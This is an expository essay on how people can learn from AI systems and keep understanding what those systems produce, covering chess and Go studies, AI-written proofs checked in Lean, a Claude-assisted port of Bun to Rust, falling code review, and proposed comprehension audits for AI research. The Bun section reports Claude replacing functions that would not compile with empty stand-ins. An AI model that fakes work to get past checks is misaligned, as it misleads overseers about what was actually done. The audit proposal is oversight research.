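The players may have learned more than their scores show. The 2023 version reports that in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. A player who considers a move she would once have overlooked has learned something, even if she doesn't yet trust the move.

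Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. A net gain of 11 puzzles, spread over eight rises, three ties and two falls, implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the 13 results come from only four people, so they are not independent.

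The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The first player's score of zero may have been partly bad luck. Someone with a one-in-five chance of solving each puzzle would miss all 12 about 7 per cent of the time, and would then probably do better on the next 12 without learning anything. The researchers also acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this.

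The researchers compared concept lessons with random ones when the students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not when they were grandmasters. They could have made a similar comparison by also giving each grandmaster new puzzles on concepts he or she had not studied. If those scores had risen just as much, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the particular concepts. The study does show that top players can follow some of AlphaZero's unusual plans and soon choose similar ones. It did not include weaker players, who might need easier lessons first.

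The experiment also shows that much of microscope AI remains to be worked out. The researchers used the network's internals to group the puzzles, but the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, and nobody could teach them the concepts directly. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label is an oversimplification.

### New words for a model's concepts

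People often name concepts that are awkward to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The researchers added an invented word and adjusted only that word's numbers. Each training example was a question that ended by using the word to request a particular kind of answer, followed by an answer of that kind. The model learned the word's meaning from these examples.

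The researchers tested seven simple concepts, such as flattering answers and deliberately wrong ones. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the new word closed:

(result with the word − normal result) / (training examples − normal result)

The model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word cut answers to about two sentences, closing 98 per cent of this gap. The average across the seven concepts was 92 per cent, and the lowest figure was 36 per cent, for long answers.

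The model could often describe the new words, although nobody had trained it to define them. Its description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by substituting them for the new word and measuring the effect. Descriptions that another AI model compiled from a dozen of Gemma's replies closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, while the best single synonyms closed only 39 per cent.

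When the researchers asked Gemma about an invented word for single-sentence answers, it suggested a surprising synonym, "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also reduced the median length for a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes their test because it changes the model's behaviour, but it would not tell a person what the invented word means. A description can therefore pass the test without being comprehensible to people.

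Most of the concepts were already familiar to people. The closest thing to a concept unique to machines was a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a given alternative. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. Someone could use this word to request such answers without knowing what they have in common.

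A name could still help people learn, because a group of biologists could use it to collect examples of a pattern, argue about borderline cases and build further concepts. But the experiments with such words involved only models, and nobody has yet tested whether people can learn them. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, each new concept slowed readers down, and naming it didn't make them faster. A new word is probably worth the effort only if people will use it often.

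### Better than studying alone

In 1988 Donald Michie, whose account of the Toronto chess games appears earlier, proposed standards for machine learning that include what people gain from it. A weak system only improves its own performance. A strong one can also express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system has to teach, so that people do better on new cases than they would by studying examples on their own. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, write the effect as

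E = average score after the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Both groups have to take the test without their study material. If people score 70 per cent after an explanation and 65 per cent after studying alone, E is 5 points, even if everyone scored 40 per cent at the start. The chess study measured improvement from before to after, but it had no comparison group that studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't calculate E from its results.

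Some systems have met the standard. Ai and colleagues cite earlier experiments, several by members of the same group, in which people learned from explanations of short logic programs. But experts had to write templates to turn each program into English. The new study tested whether language models could do this work.

The task was to find a single faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test divides the possible locations into two equal groups, because either result then rules out half of them. If the smaller group contains a share p of the locations, the expected information in bits is

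H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from the other four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices of test by how much information each gave, rescaling the results so that the best available test in each circuit scored 1 and a useless one scored 0.

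A learning program worked out the strategy in five steps, each building on the earlier ones. It first learned to identify the components that send all their power through a given point, then to divide the circuit at that point, count the components in each group, compare different divisions and pick the most even one. Language models turned the resulting program into explanations, and other language models rated those explanations. The researchers checked the highest-rated quarter for errors and chose which to use.

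The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the rest, 40 learned by practising with feedback, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The lessons came in three stages, on following the power, dividing the circuit and choosing the test. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five about circuits and ten about the related problems of finding a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

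The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem. The p-values were 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists, so differences of the size observed would often occur by chance. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small, but there was no sign of a large one.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, those given the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests than those who practised alone, by about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations again made no difference. The benefit from the experts' explanations is worth following up but tentative, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and it had fewer than 20 people per condition on average. For lists, the experts' explanations helped only the slow readers in this group,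 and for water pipes they helped mainly the fast readers, on the harder questions. Such inconsistent patterns often appear when researchers compare many small groups.

Language models had rated the new explanations above hand-written templates like those that helped people learn in the earlier studies. The models probably favored detail, and Ai and colleagues suggest that the detail overwhelmed the learners. Developers who use another AI model to choose the best explanations may therefore choose ones that people learn less from.

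The study shows that a correct, highly rated explanation, presented in a sensible sequence, can still add nothing to what people learn from practice. It does not show whether teaching in stages works, because all three groups went through the same stages.

### Help that replaces learning

People can also do better while they have an AI system and worse once they lose it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that was instructed to give hints instead of answers and included solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. A third group had only their textbooks and notes.

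The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. On a later exam without any AI, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the group with only textbooks, apparently because they had relied on the chatbot too heavily. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but its students did no better on the exam than the textbook group. By Michie's standard, neither chatbot taught the students anything extra.

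Hints keep the student working within her zone of proximal development, while a finished answer lets her skip the task. The results suggest that this difference matters. They also show why performance with help is a poor measure of learning, since the students with hints more than doubled their practice scores. Similarly, an engineer who uses an AI assistant to interpret a network could produce better reports while becoming worse at spotting a wrong one herself.

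Evidence from the game of Go is more hopeful. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and astonished commentators with move 37 of the second game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves became better.

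There was no control group of professionals unaffected by AlphaGo, so other changes in training may have contributed. Some players may also have memorised the programs' opening moves without understanding them. Still, the professionals chose their moves without a program's help, which makes the evidence more relevant to learning than practice scores with a chatbot. They had years to study, a strong reason to do so, and frequent games in which to test their understanding, whereas the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had four examples of each concept.

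### Whether there is always a next stage

A staged course works only if a person can manage every step with help. Nobody has shown that such a course exists for every concept. Suppose a model's judgement depends on 50 quantities that all interact, and no smaller group of them means anything by itself. A teacher could name the quantities one at a time, but the student would have nothing to understand until she could handle all 50 together. People can combine familiar items into larger ones, as they do with the letters CIA, but only if the combinations are worth remembering.

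We can't tell from the AlphaZero study how common this problem is, because its filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. Some of the concepts they removed were probably useless or well known, but others may have been valuable and hard to teach.

The stages could come from the AI system's own training. AlphaZero's earlier versions range from beginner to far beyond human strength. McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became detectable in its activations around the time its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. A teacher could compare successive versions and build each lesson around what the newer one had learned. Schut and colleagues used earlier versions to choose positions and students, but not to plan a sequence of lessons. The order in which a network learns might not suit people, because it can learn many things at once that a person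 has to learn separately.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a gap in understanding that teaching can't close. It presents imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans are free to study the world but can help the ants only by giving them information. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, although some ants still can't escape a predator they know about. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans understand it but can't explain infectious disease to the ants, who are helpless against it.

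Conitzer's story addresses proposals for superintelligent AI that only answers questions. It suggests that people might gain little from what such a system knows, even if it were honest and eager to help. In another memoir, the humans are also allowed to take actions that the ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony, which saves some ants for a while. But they aren't allowed to use an antifungal treatment, because it is too far beyond what ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

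The humans could perhaps have given the ants a simple signal to avoid certain places. People similarly teach children to wash their hands before teaching them about bacteria. But the ants would never learn the reason for the rule, so they would have to follow it on trust and could never tell a good rule from a bad one.

The thought experiment assumes that the ants can't learn about disease, so it doesn't show that people would be in the same position. Humans have language and writing, and each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. Conitzer discusses the possibility that AI will understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as people could after a few generations of work. In that case, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, given a lot of effort and help.

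He finds it plausible that language, culture and AI assistance could take human understanding much further, but he sees no good reason to be confident that it can reach everything important. He suggests quantum physics as evidence of a limit, since people still struggle to grasp it intuitively a century after its development. Yet physicists can use quantum theory to predict what will happen when they change an experiment, which is most of what Weld's test of intelligibility requires. They learned to do this through a long series of intermediate lessons, and many never got the intuitive picture they wanted. Reliable predictions might be enough for overseeing an AI system.

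### Learning time and new models

Even when the stages exist, learning them takes time. If an expert needs ten hours to learn one concept from an AI system, a thousand such concepts would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Developers now replace their leading models within months. If new models add 200 important concepts a year and one person can learn 50, that person falls 150 further behind each year. Four specialists could keep up by dividing the concepts, but only if each can understand their share without knowing the others'. If a decision depends on concepts from all four fields, somebody also has to learn how they fit together.

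People who learn about chess or proteins from a model can take years over it, because a sound chess plan or a true pattern in protein sequences remains valid when a stronger model comes out. But knowledge of how one particular model works may be out of date when its successor arrives, which is a serious problem for anyone responsible for monitoring the latest system. Before anyone spends months designing a course on a model's concepts, it would be worth checking whether other models, including newer ones, have the same concepts.

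## Following long proofs and large programs written by AI

What an AI system produces can also be too long for one person to follow, however well anyone understands the system itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of computer code. At five seconds a line, reading it would take one person nearly 12 years of full-time work. Yampolskiy had warned of proofs too long for anyone to survey, and this is one of them. But mathematicians and programmers have a lot of practice in dividing long products into parts and relying on parts they haven't read.

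### Lemmas, and what a reader can skip

A lemma is a result that mathematicians prove in order to use it in other proofs, and its statement serves as its interface. Here is a small dependency graph in the form of a table:

| Result | Statement | Its proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor | |
| B | A number that divides two numbers also divides their sum and their difference | |
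| C | If a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors | B |
| D | Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way | A, C |
| E | There are infinitely many primes | A, B |

To understand E, a reader only has to follow the last column back to A and B. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. By A, the result has a prime divisor. If that prime were on the list, it would divide both the product and the product plus 1, so by B it would divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so every finite list leaves out at least one prime.

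The reader needs the statements of A and B for this but not their proofs, and she can ignore C and D. In a proof with 10,000 lemmas that each use three others, she could follow any single step by reading three other statements. This would not give her an overview, because the graph doesn't show which lemmas contain the important ideas. The lemmas also need short, meaningful statements, which an AI system would not produce by cutting a proof at arbitrary points.

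### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Alpöge used Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s for verifying software. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. For example, to use A in the proof above, the author has to supply a number and a proof that the number is above 1. Without that proof, the kernel rejects the step, however obvious it seems to a person.

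The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so even a language model that often makes mistakes can produce a proof that people can rely on. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran Alpöge's code through several checkers, and concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

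The code may also prove the wrong statement. Suppose somebody writes E as "for every prime p there is a prime q with q ≥ p". The kernel will accept a one-line proof, because q can be p itself, and the result is worthless. Replacing ≥ with > corrects the statement, unless somebody has defined "prime" to mean "odd number". People therefore still have to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of axioms the proof assumes, which Lean can print.

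People can usually check whether a formally verified result is true by reading far less than the whole proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of its Astra model found. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalized each of them in Lean. The document has 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can skip most of them and read the formal statements and definitions. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, though. Experts who went through the document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

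### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring ones. If someone cuts off two opposite corners, no arrangement of 31 dominoes will cover the other 62 squares. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement, but the log of its search would prove it only for this board. A person can also see why it is true. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so there are 32 squares of one colour left and only 30 of the other. Someone who understands this can also say what happens if any other two squares of the same colour are missing, which is the kind of what-if question in Weld's test.

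Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves mathematicians with something like the log. Alpöge published no paper in English, and Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend months searching the code for insights. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) puts the proof's length at about 250,000 pages. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, is a 900-page draft that specialists can read but have not finished checking.

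In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people understanding, so they don't count Alpöge's code as a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Anyone who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a lemma can use it now, because using a lemma requires only its statement. But the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. They won't have that new mathematics until somebody can follow the code.

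### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalizing a proof can also improve people's understanding of it. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help formalizing a theorem about liquid vector spaces that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof was so intricate that he still had small doubts, and he suspected nobody else had dared to look at the details. A group led by Johan Commelin took on the challenge, which Scholze called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They worked from a blueprint that divided the proof into small lemmas, written in ordinary mathematical language, and included a graph of how the lemmas depended on each other. Lean verified the hardest part about six months later and the complete theorem in July 2022.

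In a post on the Xena Project blog in June 2021, Scholze wrote that he had learned what makes the proof work. When he set the challenge, he hadn't understood why his own argument succeeded, or why it had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated number system. The formalization required a good deal of convex geometry for the sake of one well-known lemma. This made him realise that the key step turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it much easier to work with.)

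Scholze also wrote that he could not keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Lean always displayed the current goal, so Commelin could look just one or two steps ahead, formalize those steps and move on.

But people gained this understanding by choosing the lemmas, getting stuck, and finding out which parts of the argument mattered. When an AI system produces the formal proof on its own, nobody has to do this work, and people may be certain that the proof is correct without having learned anything from it.

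### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and belong to 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a Lean version and about 216 had no machine check. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) points out that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong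 sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

The manuscripts have been difficult to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician looks up the solution to one of his favourite problems and finds it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but complaints about understanding have been widespread. Even before the release, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had warned in an open letter that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. After the release, Tao shared a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to suspend their work with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Mediafax's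 *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes the group as calling the release a demonstration of power instead of scholarship.

The professor who wrote the CNA commentary partly blames his own field, which he thinks now gives more prestige to proofs than to understanding them. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding the major results, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company also plans to improve the exposition in future releases. OpenAI's earlier experiments in training models to write checkable solutions suggest that this is possible, though it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

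Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs. The full Riemann hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function on the vertical line at 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only places them to the left of some fixed boundary below 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) describes two manuscripts, one with a boundary at 7/8 and the other at 11/12. The second proves less, but people had edited it to make it more readable. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the second manuscript to be correct. This weaker version may have served as an intermediate technology, since it gave specialists a readable text that built on methods some of them already knew.

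### Porting Bun in 11 days

A large program rarely has a short statement of everything it should do, so programmers can't rely on a proof assistant's kernel as mathematicians can. But they can run the program and see what it does.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language that relies on programmers to release memory at the right moment. Mistakes with memory kept causing crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The port took 11 days in May and about $165,000 of computing. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success. However, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside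 Anthropic's Claude Code program, a good sign that the new version is in use.

The port added about a million lines, and nobody could have read them all carefully in 11 days. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, and two others looked for mistakes without seeing its reasoning. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude fixed.

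The port then had to pass the project's tests. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well for the old version and the new one. On Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

The Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that, in Sumner's view, anyone who understands the old version understands the new one. The old program therefore serves as an explanation of the new one, and Sumner read much of the code with the two versions side by side. The team plans to gradually turn the port into more typical Rust, so its members can follow each change from a version they already know.

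### What types, tests and boundaries miss

A type specifies what kind of data a piece of code accepts and returns. The compiler checks types without running the program, so the result holds for every input. But code can have the right types and do nothing useful. When Sumner asked Claude to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. In addition, about 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

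Tests would expose most empty functions, because they compare what the code does with what it should do, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one case, a single line both checked a value and added a file to a list. That line always runs in Zig, but the similar line in Rust runs only in the version that developers use for debugging, so the version that users received no longer added the file. In another, Claude used a provisional value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that the tests evidently never reached but some real projects did.

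Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so the similarity that made the port easy to follow also hid its mistakes.

Boundaries between modules limit how much of a program a person has to read to change one part. Sumner divided the new code into about 100 packages, mainly to make it compile faster. To do this, he had to remove circular dependencies, where two parts depend on each other, so a reader has to study them together. A boundary helps only if the code behind it matches its description, which somebody still has to test.

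The port was also an unusually favourable case, because the old program's behaviour defined what the new one should do. For a new program, somebody has to decide what counts as correct. If the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, the same mistake about the task may appear in both, and the incorrect code will then pass every test.

### More code, less reading

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is added. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and AI tools were writing about 90 per cent of the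 changes. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, an increase of about 46 per cent.

People read a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company's pull requests roughly tripled over the same period, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent.

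The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that it misses some defects and is a weak measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. It also doesn't measure whether developers understand the code. Reviewing a colleague's code is one of the main ways developers learn how it works, so a company that reviews less code could release working software for a year while fewer and fewer of its employees could explain it.

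The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

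### Making the next version wait

One remedy would be to let an AI system leading research or engineering start on each new version of its work only after the people in charge had understood the previous one. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing the leading AI developers that requires evidence that people understand what they are building before development continues. Other proposals for slowing AI research rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on computing power, or a delay before a new model may help with research.

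Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to fill the gap. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the staff responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff would get little notice and could not use AI to answer. For every important aspect of the design, code and results, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. They would have to explain the trained model's behavior only as far as the industry in general understands it. If they failed, the company would have to hold back every release that depended on the work until they could explain it adequately.

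These audits are only samples. If a share p of all contributions would fail, then n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails, but if only one in 20 would fail, the chance drops to 58 per cent. The audits could therefore show that a company was generally losing track of its work, but most contributions would still go ahead without anyone proving that they understood them.

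Projects would take much longer if people had to understand every version. Suppose an AI system needs one day to build each of ten versions, and the team needs four days to understand each one. If the system pauses after each version until the team understands it, the project takes 50 days instead of ten. Building each version while the team studied the previous one would save only nine of those 50 days, and the system would then be extending something the team did not yet understand.

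The reading time can still be acceptable. At 500 lines an hour, reading the million new lines of Bun once would take about 2,000 hours, a year's work for one person or five weeks for ten. That is slow compared with 11 days, but it is a third of the work Sumner thought a port by hand would require.

Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to add only modest overhead, but nobody has measured the overhead because no company has tried the audits. They accept that competition would tempt companies to weaken the audits, and think binding rules from outside would be the best protection. They suggest starting with a pilot at one leading developer, in which a failed audit would not yet stop anything.
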